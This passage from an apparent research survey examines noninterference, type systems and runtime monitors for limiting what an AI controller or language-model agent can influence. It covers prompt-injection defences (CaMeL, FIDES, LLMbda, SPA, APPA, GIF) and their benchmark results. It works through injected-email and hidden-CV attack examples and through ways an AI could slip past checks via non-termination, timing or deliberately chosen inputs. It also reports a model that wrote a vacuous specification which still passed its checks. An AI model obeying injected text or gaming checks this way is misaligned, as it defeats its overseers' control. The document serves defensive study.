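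If Z may depend on U, then Z := U is a permitted behaviour, and noninterference will usually fail when P depends on Z. Under the strict two-run definition, noninterference can fail even without any influence from U, because Z can differ between two runs with the same set-point.

Switching to the generalized definition doesn't solve the problem, because the property can hold in the model and fail in the real building. In an example adapted from *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), P := U + Z and Z can be any integer. This model satisfies generalized noninterference, because every value of P is possible whatever U is. But if Z is always 0 in the building, then P equals U and the AI controls P completely. Strict noninterference avoids this weakness. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) classes it as a *subset-closed* hyperproperty, meaning that if it holds for a set of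 runs, it also holds for every subset of those runs. It therefore carries over from the over-approximation to the building, but it is harder to satisfy than the generalized property.

A failed proof may also be a false alarm. Murray and Lowe's *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* considers trusted components surrounded by components that might do anything, and shows that comparing several behaviours at once can produce false violations because the behaviours may be inconsistent with each other. For the building, an analyst could avoid this by requiring Z to follow the same unknown rule in both runs. But if that rule can depend on U, Z := U is still allowed.

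The alternative is to assume that Z does not vary with U. Both runs then have the same Z, so if P depends only on Z, the proof succeeds. But the proof then assumes the answer to the original question, which was whether U influences Z.

Researchers who study security protocols have run into the same difficulty. Their models often include a *scheduler*, which settles anything the model leaves open, such as who receives a message first. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, describe a receiver that privately picks one of two senders at random and announces "ok". The announcement is the same either way, so it should not reveal the sender. But if the scheduler can see the private choice, it can reveal the sender by routing the announcement to a different listener for each one. *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (2007) shows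 that the dining cryptographers protocol, a method for sending anonymous messages, also fails if every scheduler is allowed. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), nearly every protocol would be insecure if the scheduler's choices could depend on the secret.

These researchers therefore restrict what information the scheduler has access to. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives a good reason for this, which is that real scheduling devices have no access to the secrets inside the components. An engineer may sometimes have a similar reason to think that Z is independent of U, for instance if Z is a battery-powered clock in a sealed box. Such a reason is much harder to find for people, because they can feel the heat and read the log.

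### Testing for influence by experiment

Another approach is to intervene on U in the real building and measure P. The result then includes the effects of any Z, even one nobody has thought of. Tschantz and colleagues developed such *information-flow experiments* to find out how websites use data about their visitors, since outsiders cannot inspect the code.

Suppose an engineer picks five of ten nights at random, uses a high set-point on those nights and a low one on the others, and counts the failed lock commands.

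| Set-point | Failed commands each night | Average |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7.8 |
| Low | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.2 |

If the set-point has no effect, these ten numbers would have been the same whichever nights the engineer had picked. A *permutation test* therefore compares all 252 ways of choosing five nights out of ten. Only the actual choice and the one that swaps the 5 for the 6 give the "high" group an average of at least 7.8. The probability of a result this extreme by chance is 2/252, or about 0.8%, which is good evidence that the set-point affects the lock.

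The nights had to be chosen at random. If the AI had chosen them, it might have picked the coldest ones, and the cold might have caused the failures. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) similarly argues that records of an AI agent's past runs cannot by themselves identify the effect of intervening. Its method randomises the interventions and needs access only to the agent's inputs and outputs. The method must also account for how one intervention changes later states and decisions, which makes its effect depend on what happens afterwards.

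Permutation tests don't require the nights to be independent of each other, which is useful because a lock's battery may run down over the ten nights. Tschantz and colleagues compared a permutation test with the common χ² test, which assumes independence. In each of 20 runs, they randomly chose five of ten automated browsers to visit websites about cars, left the other five idle, and collected the adverts Google showed to all ten. A permutation test on the number of car-related adverts found a significant difference in 18 runs, and the χ² test found one in all 20. But when they repeated the experiment with no browsers visiting car sites, the χ² test still gave 12 significant results, while the permutation test gave one.

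### Why finding no effect proves little

An experiment can easily miss a real influence. In the same 20 runs, Tschantz and colleagues also used a cruder measure, whether each browser had seen any car-related adverts, and found no significant difference in any run. In another experiment, Google inferred a visitor's gender only after about 30 hours of browsing, so a one-day test would have missed that inference.

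There is also a more fundamental limit. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no *black-box* method, meaning one that relies only on inputs and outputs, can be sound in either direction:

- Suppose a method reports influence after some interaction with a system. Another system could produce exactly the same outputs whatever its inputs were. The method would report influence there too, and would be wrong.
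- Suppose a method reports no influence. Another system could behave identically on the inputs that the method tried, but respond differently to some other input. The method would again be wrong. This argument needs only two possible inputs for the source and two possible outputs for the observer.

Random assignment helps control the first kind of error. A system that ignores its inputs is unlikely to produce outputs that match the random assignment by chance, and the permutation test calculates how unlikely. Random assignment doesn't help in the same way with the second kind. Suppose the lock's firmware has a fault that opens the door after the hourly set-points 15, 22.5, 15 and 22.5 °C. An engineer choosing one of the 16 set-points at random every hour would take about seven and a half years on average to produce this sequence, but an AI that knew about the fault could produce it in an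 afternoon.

More testing can put an upper bound on how often random set-points affect the lock, but noninterference also covers set-points that the AI chooses deliberately. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that showing noninterference scientifically would require building a theory of how the system works and proving the property within it. Such a theory would be a world model, and applying the proof to the real system would again require the closure assumption.

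## How type systems track influence through a program

Experiments on inputs and outputs can't establish noninterference, but a compiler can prove it for every possible input without running the program. It does this using the program's text and the definition of the programming language, which specifies what each command does.

Denning and Denning designed their 1977 check as a small addition to a compiler. Each variable has a fixed label, and as the compiler reads each command, it checks that the labels permit every flow the command could cause. In an *explicit flow*, the program copies a value into a variable or uses it to calculate the variable's new value, as in `lock := setpoint`. In an *implicit flow*, the value only determines whether some other command runs.

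In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) turned this check into a type system and proved that every program it accepts satisfies a form of noninterference. A type system is a set of rules that lets a compiler reject mistakes such as adding a number to a name, and in this one the types are security labels.

### The typing rules

For integrity we need two labels, trusted and untrusted. We write trusted ≤ untrusted because trusted data may flow into untrusted variables but not the reverse. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is untrusted if either label is untrusted. The label of an expression is the join of the labels of its variables, and constants are trusted.

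To catch implicit flows, the compiler also keeps a *program-counter label*, or pc. This is the join of the labels of all the tests that the current command sits inside. It starts as trusted. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, write the rules in this form:

- *Assignment*: `x := e` passes if label(e) ⊔ pc ≤ label(x).
- *Conditional*: `if e then c₁ else c₂` passes if c₁ and c₂ both pass with the pc raised to label(e) ⊔ pc.
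- *Loop*: `while e do c` passes if c passes with the pc raised to label(e) ⊔ pc.

When one command follows another, both must type-check under the same pc. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the rules forbid a program from assigning an untrusted value to a trusted variable, and from assigning any value to a trusted variable in code guarded by a test that reads untrusted data.

### Checking a heating controller

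The program below runs once an hour. It numbers the 16 set-points from 0 (15 °C) to 15 (22.5 °C) and turns the valve up one notch at a time until it reaches the AI's set-point. If a sensor reports an open window, the program turns the valve back down. It then unlocks the door if the tenant has pressed a button, and locks it otherwise.

```
 1  valve := 0
 2  while valve < setpoint do
 3      valve := valve + 1
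 4  if window = 1 then
 5      valve := 0
 6  if button = 1 then
 7      lock := 0
 8  else
 9      lock := 1
10  button := 0
```

The engineer labels `setpoint` and `valve` untrusted, and `window`, `button` and `lock` trusted. The compiler then checks each assignment.

| Line | Label of the new value | pc | Label of the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trusted | trusted | untrusted |
| 3 | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted |
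| 5 | trusted | trusted | untrusted |
| 7 and 9 | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| 10 | trusted | trusted | trusted |

The pc is untrusted on line 3 because the test on line 2 reads the set-point. It becomes trusted again on line 4 because the program reaches that line no matter how many times the loop ran. No line puts anything untrusted into a trusted variable, so the compiler accepts the program.

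Suppose the engineer adds the safety rule that lets people out of an overheating flat, by changing line 6 to `if button = 1 or valve > 14 then`. Lines 7 and 9 still assign only constants, so there is no explicit flow into `lock`. But the test now reads `valve`, which makes the pc untrusted on both lines, so neither may assign to `lock`. The compiler rightly rejects the program, because when the window is shut and nobody has pressed the button, a set-point of 22.5 °C unlocks the door and every other set-point locks it.

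Engineers can write a few labels by hand, and a compiler can infer most of the rest. Smith points out in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* that this inference is efficient when the labels form a lattice. For arbitrary orderings the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method.

### The soundness theorem

Volpano and colleagues proved that if an accepted program runs from two starting memories that agree on every trusted variable, and both runs finish, the final memories also agree on every trusted variable. For the accepted controller, the lock therefore ends up in the same position whatever the set-point, as long as the button is the same.

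The proof uses two lemmas. One is that a trusted expression reads only trusted variables, so it has the same value in both runs. The other, called *confinement*, is that a command accepted with an untrusted pc assigns only to untrusted variables. Both runs therefore take the same branch at a trusted test. They may take different branches at an untrusted test, but neither branch changes a trusted variable. Every assignment to a trusted variable therefore has the same effect in both runs. This is much like the step-consistency condition in an unwinding proof, except that the compiler checks it using only the variables each command mentions.

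Researchers have used proof assistants to confirm results of this kind for parts of real languages. Barthe lists a type system for a fragment of Java bytecode and an information-flow analyser for SPARK, a language based on Ada.

The theorem covers data that a program reads, so it doesn't by itself limit what an AI can affect by writing the program. An AI could write the one-line program `lock := 0`, which the compiler would accept because constants are trusted. The theorem still holds, since no untrusted variable affected the lock, but the AI chose the lock's value. A simple remedy is to start the pc as untrusted for any code that the AI wrote. By the confinement lemma, such code can't assign to a trusted variable.

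### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only if both runs finish, so the property it guarantees is called *termination-insensitive noninterference*. Suppose the engineer deletes line 1 of the controller, so the valve starts where the last run left it, and changes the test on line 2 to `valve ≠ setpoint`. If the valve is at 10 and the AI picks 5, the loop counts upwards forever. The program never reaches the lines that control the lock, and the tenant's button stops working. The compiler accepts this version because nothing inside the loop assigns to a trusted variable.

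Askarov and colleagues show that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit per run in this way. This contradicts a common defense of the weaker property, which is that such leaks are limited to one bit per run. Their example program publishes 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number published is the secret. Denning-style checkers such as Jif accept this program.

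They also proved that an attacker can't do much better than counting, since no accepted program can reliably leak a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length in bits. This helps protect a 128-bit key, which would take far too long to count to, but not a set-point of only four bits.

A stronger property would also cover termination. The compiler would then have to prove that loops finish, which is difficult, or forbid every loop that depends on untrusted data, which would rule out line 2 of the original controller. Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, consider the weaker property reasonable for code trusted not to exploit termination aggressively, but say that untrusted code calls for the stronger one. Code written by a capable AI seems to count as untrusted.

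The theorem also covers only what the semantics of the language describes. The semantics used by Volpano and colleagues includes memory and commands but no clock, so the theorem doesn't cover timing. Denning and Denning had already said that their check could not cover running time, power consumption, noise or electromagnetic radiation.

New language features can break the theorem too. Smith gives a program with three threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Each thread obeys the typing rules, but together they always copy a secret into a public variable, provided the scheduler gives every thread its turn. Exceptions can also leak secrets. Suppose an array index is out of range only when a certain bit of the secret is 0. The error then makes the program skip the next assignment, which reveals the bit. Language designers have to add rules for each such feature and prove the theorem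 again.

Finally, the compiler takes the labels of the inputs as given. The engineer labelled `button` trusted, but a tenant may press it because the flat is too hot. The set-point then affects the lock through the tenant, outside the program. The theorem still holds for each run, but applying it to the building again requires the closure assumption.

### Harmless programs that fail the check

A sound check of this kind has to reject some harmless programs. Denning and Denning point out that an exact one would solve the halting problem, meaning that it could determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that. Their check therefore rejects any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if the flow could never happen. A very simple example is

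`if setpoint > 7 then lock := 1 else lock := 1`

which locks the door either way. The rules reject it because it assigns to `lock` inside an untrusted test.

A more realistic case is a program that uses the same variable twice:

`x := setpoint; valve := x; x := button; lock := 1 - x`

The set-point never reaches the lock, but no fixed label for `x` lets the program type-check. The first command fails if `x` is trusted, and the last fails if `x` is untrusted. A *flow-sensitive* type system, such as Hunt and Sands's, lets the label of `x` change during the program. It accepts every assignment and gives the variable the label of its new value, joined with the pc. The compiler enforces the policy only where the program sends something out, for example to the door.

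Li and Zhang (2017), in *Towards a Flow- and Path-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis*, get the same precision by renaming. After the third command, their method treats `x` as a new variable with its own fixed label. Their system also accepts some programs that Hunt and Sands's system rejects, such as

`if summer = 1 then y := 0 else y := setpoint; if summer = 1 then lock := y`

Here `y` holds the set-point only outside summer and reaches the lock only in summer. Li and Zhang give `y` a label that depends on the value of `summer`, so the compiler can verify that `y` never carries the set-point to the lock.

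Better analysis removes false alarms like these, but it doesn't help when the influence is real but unimportant. Suppose the building's software averages the temperatures of all its flats. The temperature in flat A is untrusted, so the average is untrusted, and so are the boiler schedule that depends on the average and the fuel order that depends on the schedule. After a while, little remains trusted. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) conclude in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that this tendency, known as *label creep*, makes systems that compute labels at run time too restrictive for general use.

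An operator that relabels an untrusted value as trusted would stop the untrusted label from spreading. But Volpano and colleagues note that their theorem does not hold for a language with such an operator, so relabelling needs its own rules. Smith reports that information-flow analysis had made little practical impact despite much research and two mature tools, and suggests that noninterference is often stricter than people want.

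### Checking labels while the program runs

Instead of a compiler, a *monitor* can track the labels while the program runs by storing one beside each value. It can't check noninterference directly, because noninterference is a property of multiple runs and the monitor has access to only one. But it can enforce a stricter rule that is checkable on a single run and implies noninterference, such as "never assign to a trusted variable inside a branch whose condition is untrusted".

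Monitoring works well when labels are fixed. Sabelfeld and Russo show in *From dynamic to static and back* that, for a simple language, it gives the same guarantee as a Denning-style check, which is termination-insensitive noninterference. A monitor slows the program down, but it can handle code that doesn't exist until run time. It is also more permissive, because it stops only the runs that reach a forbidden command. If a program copies the set-point to the lock only in maintenance mode, a compiler would reject the whole program, but a monitor would let it run outside that mode.

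Stopping a program can also be influence, however. Given the command `if valve > 14 then lock := 0`, a monitor with fixed labels stops the program when the set-point is 22.5 °C and lets it continue otherwise. The AI can therefore shut down the controller, although it can't unlock the door. The guarantee permits the shutdown because it doesn't cover termination.

Flow-sensitive labels cause a more serious problem. Let `hot` be an untrusted variable that is 1 when the set-point is high and 0 otherwise, and consider this program:

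```
lock := 1; flag := 0
if hot = 1 then flag := 1
if flag = 0 then lock := 0
send lock to the door
```

An obvious monitor would label each variable according to its latest assignment.

| | `hot` is 1 | `hot` is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First test | `flag` becomes 1, untrusted | `flag` stays 0, trusted |
| Second test | `lock` stays 1, trusted | `lock` becomes 0, trusted |
| Sent to the door | 1, labelled trusted | 0, labelled trusted |

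The AI controls the lock completely, yet the monitor allows both commands. In each run, part of the influence passes through an assignment that the program skipped, and the monitor does not record it.

Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that a *purely dynamic* monitor cannot both guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference and leave alone every program that the flow-sensitive type system accepts. A monitor is purely dynamic if it never examines commands ahead of the current one or in branches the program didn't take.

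The proof uses two altered versions of a program like the one above. The first replaces `lock := 0` with a command that does nothing. The type system accepts this version because nothing untrusted reaches the lock, so the monitor must let it run. When `hot` is 1, the original program takes the same steps, because `lock := 0` is in the branch that doesn't run. The monitor cannot distinguish the two programs, so it must let the original run as well. The second version replaces `flag := 1` with the command that does nothing, and the same argument applies when `hot` is 0. The monitor therefore allows both runs of the original program, which send different commands to the door.

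The mistake is easy to make. Russo and Sabelfeld found it in a published method by Peter Ørbæk for tracking which data a program can trust.

One solution is a stricter rule called *no-sensitive-upgrade*, which predates *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) but is described there. In integrity terms, the rule stops a program as soon as it tries to change a trusted variable inside a branch that depends on an untrusted test. Here it would stop the run at `flag := 1`. But it would also stop a harmless program that set the flag and never used it, and the AI could again decide whether the program stops.

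The other solution is a *hybrid* monitor, which scans the branch the program skipped and marks every variable assigned there as untrusted. When `hot` is 0, the scan finds `flag := 1`, so `flag` becomes untrusted and the second test makes `lock` untrusted. When `hot` is 1, the scan of the second branch finds `lock := 0`, so `lock` again becomes untrusted. In both runs the monitor can block the final command or replace it with a default, such as keeping the door locked. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that these monitors are sound and accept more than the flow-sensitive type system does.

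A hybrid monitor needs the code for the branches the program skipped. This is easy to get for a controller written by an engineer. But when an AI agent chooses each step as it runs, no code specifies what it would have done after reading something else. A system that labels such an agent's data must either treat everything the agent does after reading untrusted data as untrusted, or accept a weaker guarantee.

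## Information-flow control around language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that prompts a model, runs the *tools* the model selects (for example, to read an email or send a payment), adds the results to the conversation, and prompts the model again. Researchers have built several systems that label an agent's data and check the labels before each tool call.

Most of these systems address *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions in text it should only read. Suppose a language-model agent now runs the heating in flat A. It reads the tenant's email to learn when guests are coming, and it has one tool for the valve and another for the door lock. A stranger could send the tenant an email with instructions for the agent to unlock the door.

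The untrusted source here is the email. The designers usually trust the model's own decisions as long as no untrusted text has influenced them. For example, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) excludes failures of the model's own alignment and gives any constant the model writes into a plan the same label as the user's request. Those labels would not stop the model if it decided by itself to unlock the door.

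Fewer systems treat the model as the untrusted source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, as operating systems treat programs, and enforce every rule outside it. Moon and Varshney's containment verification takes this approach. The labelling systems are still relevant to confining an AI output, because many of their mechanisms work whichever source is untrusted.

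### One label for the whole context

In an ordinary program, an information-flow system can label each variable separately. A language model computes its output from all the text in its context, so any part of that text may have influenced any part of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls separating these influences an open research challenge. Without a way to do so, the safe rule is to give the output the join of the labels of all the text in the context.

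This is an extreme form of label creep. Once the heating agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, even if it only repeats the tenant's own request. The agent then can't operate a lock that accepts only trusted commands for the rest of the conversation.

The same thing happens with confidentiality. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) labels information with the set of people who may receive it and a level of trust. A combined label keeps only the people who appear in both sets and takes the lower of the two trust levels, so reading more can never make an agent's label less restrictive. Suppose the tenant and the manager may both see a trusted heating log, while only the tenant may see an untrusted email. An agent that has read both gets the label ({tenant}, untrusted) and can no longer report to the manager.

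### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Most later work starts from two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES. Both build on the *dual-LLM pattern*, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison. In this pattern, a *privileged* model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads that text, has no tools, and can only return values.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

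1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program. For the heating agent, the program might find the email about the guests, ask the quarantined model what temperature they want, and send the answer to the valve.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value.
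4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool.

The privileged model writes the program without access to the email, so an instruction in the email can't add a command to unlock the door. The email can still affect the temperature, because the program uses a number from it. The policies in step 5 determine whether that is acceptable. They could allow an untrusted number for the valve, which is a designated variable, and block one for the lock.

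FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the usual loop in which the model plans again after each result. It tracks confidentiality and integrity labels for the planner's context. To check each tool call, it uses these labels and those of the call's arguments. To keep the context trusted, it can store an untrusted result in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs information from the variable, it can query a quarantined model. FIDES can optionally let through answers with only a few possible values, such as yes or no, because these limit an attacker's influence, but its designers left this option off in their evaluation.

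*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares the guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for its own agent loop, and its confidentiality tracking omits implicit flows by design. CaMeL can run whatever program its model writes, but it has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter misses some implicit flows, for the same reason that purely dynamic monitors do. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Neither problem is obvious from reading a policy.

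### A theorem for agents that write their own code

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to avoid such gaps. In their main examples, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Sending a message adds the message's labels to the conversation's. When the model replies, LLMbda runs any code in the reply with the conversation's label as its program-counter label, so everything the code computes carries at least that label, whatever the model writes.

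In LLMbda, a program can *fork* a conversation, which makes a temporary copy, and can *clear* one. These operations are enough to build a quarantined model: the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, adds the email to the copy, and keeps only the labelled answer, so the main conversation stays trusted. Programmers can choose where to use this separation, which CaMeL and FIDES build into their architecture.

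The noninterference theorem has to allow for random replies and for runs that never finish. Fix everything except the untrusted input. Let μ(q) be the probability that the agent finishes and the observer sees q with one version of that input, and let ν(q) be the same probability with another version. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the agent may run forever or a failed check may stop it. *Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* requires that some function ω satisfies

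μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

In other words, one could make the two sets of probabilities equal just by letting more runs finish. Suppose three different emails led to these results:

| | Door locked | Door unlocked | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Email 2 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Email 3 | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Emails 1 and 2 are compatible because ω can be 70% for locked and 25% for unlocked, which add up to 95%. Emails 1 and 3 are incompatible because ω would have to be at least 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%. An agent that behaved this way would violate the property.

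If the agent always finishes, the property requires the probabilities to be identical. Garby and colleagues prove that otherwise the *statistical distance* between them (half the sum of the differences) is at most the average probability of not finishing. For emails 1 and 2, the distance is 7.5% and the limit is 12.5%. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that often fails to finish. If two emails each prevent the agent from finishing half the time, every finished run could leave the door locked for one email and unlocked for the other, and the property would still hold.

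To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running a program, which skips each computation as soon as its label goes above what the observer may see. This version never uses the untrusted input, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real version, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

The proofs were checked in Lean, and they describe the same interpreter program that calls the model. One assumption is that each reply depends only on the conversation and fresh randomness. The developer must also label the real data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

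### Checking a whole plan before it runs

Girrens and Wang handle implicit flows differently. In their system, SPA, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Each step must retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, branch or loop. Because the whole plan is available, a checker can follow labels through both branches of every condition, as a Denning-style compiler does. An accepted plan runs exactly as written. If the checker rejects a plan, SPA reports a failure and does not let the model revise it, because the model could otherwise keep revising until a plan passed.

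SPA is for persistent agents, which keep results from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, reading it is harmless, but the payment goes to the attacker. SPA therefore stores each result with its label and a short description. On Tuesday the planner can read the description but not the invoice. SPA retrieves the stored value only when the plan runs. The value keeps its original label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will refuse it.

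Planning this way makes earlier results harder to reuse, but apparently not by much. With the label checks on, plans retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where a suitable one was available.

### What strict labels cost

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents everyday tasks and puts malicious instructions in the data they read. Its banking suite has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each. Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on all 144 combinations, three times with each of three models. The attack succeeded in two of these 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

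The noninterference theorem explains only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both runs in which an attack succeeded. Randori could also use *endorsement*, a declared decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, and the integrity guarantee does not cover endorsed data. With endorsement switched off, the labels blocked the attack that had succeeded, but the agent could no longer do some legitimate tasks.

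The table gives the share of 48 attack-free runs in which each agent completed the banking task. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not reported | 54.2% |
| CaMeL with policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so Randori and the unchecked version of CaMeL are statistically indistinguishable. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. But Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of that difference may come from its looser rules.

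Girrens and Wang separately measured the effects of planning first and of checking labels. They used all four AgentDojo suites and AgentDojo-MQ, their adapted version that splits each task into several requests.

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo-MQ: tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning first only | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
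| Planning first and label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks, and adding the label checks then cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The 0.2% includes two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. The checks therefore seem to add too little protection to justify the lost tasks, at least against these attacks, which mostly consist of injected instructions that planning first is designed to stop. The results are weaker evidence about attacks that plant false data for later use, where the labels should matter more.

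Fewer tasks succeed because the checker rejects many plans. About 53% of the single-request runs ended in rejection, typically because the plan sent an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. Ordinary tasks often require this, such as paying an invoice with an account number that came from outside.

### Recovering from an over-restrictive label

Kravchenko and colleagues try to make a blocked agent useful again without dropping the labels. Their system, APPA, calculates the label that a tool call would produce and checks it before making the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one operation, because a check on the label from before the call would approve the email. APPA also checks the actual result before the model reads it.

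When a call fails because the agent's label is too restrictive, reading more data can't help, so APPA looks for another way to proceed and reports it to the agent. A designated authority, such as a person or a fixed rule, can approve that exact call once. An approved transformation can remove the sensitive part of the data. If an earlier step is missing, such as a required approval, the agent can complete it first.

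The agent can also keep untrusted text out of its main conversation by reading it in a temporary *child branch*, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. The branch can return only an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as yes or no, a number in a range, or an item from a list, and never free text. The main conversation keeps its label if whoever deployed the system has decided to trust answers of this form.

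For the heating agent, a branch could read the guests' email and return one of the 16 set-points, but the email might still determine which one. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised branch can return any false answer that fits the form, and they describe their guarantee as authorised and audited release, not general noninterference. Ending the branch also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world.

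Tests of APPA used three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On Bench-Corp, the attacks succeeded in 30.0–39.5% of runs by unprotected comparison agents with permissive settings. APPA completed 64.2–76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87–91% on Bench-Corp.

The recovery methods account for much of APPA's usefulness. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. Removing the child branches reduced this to 56.5%, and removing the suggested remedies reduced it to 35.0%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

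APPA generally did better than two configurations of FIDES, but Kravchenko and colleagues set up the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies lacked several of the restrictions that Bench-Corp tests. The 1,320 runs also reuse 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 independent tasks would be.

### Measuring influence instead of forbidding it

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue that noninterference is too strong a target for a language model because any piece of the input may slightly affect any later output. They propose measuring this influence and acting only when it is large.

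A language model turns each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. GIF considers adding a little random noise to the numbers for one passage, and estimates how much the model's next token would reveal about that noise. The measure is *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. An exact calculation would be too expensive, so GIF uses the bound

mutual information ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ).

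Here τ is the noise variance and Id is the identity matrix. M, which is calculable from the model's derivatives, describes how strongly small changes to the passage affect the next token's probabilities. The last term becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches zero. Štorek and colleagues proved the bound in Lean, assuming that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. GIF estimates that the instruction has 82 bits of influence on the final recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's criteria and 16 from neutral text. A second system could then decide whether that much influence is acceptable.

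The benchmarks label which tokens are malicious or private. To test GIF's rankings, Štorek and colleagues scored each run by how many of these tokens GIF ranked near the top. They report the AUROC, the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over six models, GIF reached 0.75–0.91 on AgentDojo, depending on how many top tokens they counted. On AgentDAM, a benchmark for privacy leaks, it reached only 0.64–0.75. A method based on the model's attention scores reached 0.56–0.84 on AgentDojo and 0.54–0.57 on AgentDAM. GIF seems useful for finding suspicious passages, but it would still miss some violations.

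Its bound is also much narrower than noninterference because it covers only small changes around one prompt, whereas an attacker can replace the whole email. Suppose a model unlocks the door only after reading one particular sentence. Small changes to the numbers representing a harmless email might show almost no influence, even though a different email would open the door. Noninterference would require comparing the model's behavior on the two emails.

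### Treating the model as the untrusted source

Labels can confine the model itself if the designer labels the conversation untrusted from the start. In LLMbda, everything the model's code computed would then be untrusted, and a lock that required trusted commands would refuse all of the model's commands. The model could not avoid this by writing an endorsement into its code, because the endorsement rule never lowers a result's label below the program-counter label. Trusted code outside the conversation could still endorse an answer, so the designer would have to check that code.

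Moon and Varshney confine the model without labels. They represent the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no body, so the proof covers every action the AI could return, regardless of its capabilities or training.

The safety policy is a condition on four things, which are the state before a step, the AI's action, the resulting outside event and the state afterwards. Dafny first checks that an abstract model of the software satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. It then checks a *refinement*, which relates this model to a more detailed one:

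- The two models start in matching states.
- Every step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract model with the same action, and leads to matching states again.
- Whenever the abstract step satisfies its policy, the detailed step does too.

By induction, every run of the detailed model satisfies the policy. If the software refuses an action, the refusal counts in the proof as an event with no outside effect.

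Applying this to a real agent still requires effect exclusivity, which a network connection outside the verified interface would violate. The interface also has to be narrow, because if one permitted action is "run this command", the AI can do whatever the command line allows and the proof adds little assurance.

The policy may also be defective. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs, normally hiding the source code from the model while it wrote the safety property. When they let the model see the code for comparison, it left one field permanently empty, which made the condition on that field trivially true. The specification still passed every automatic check.

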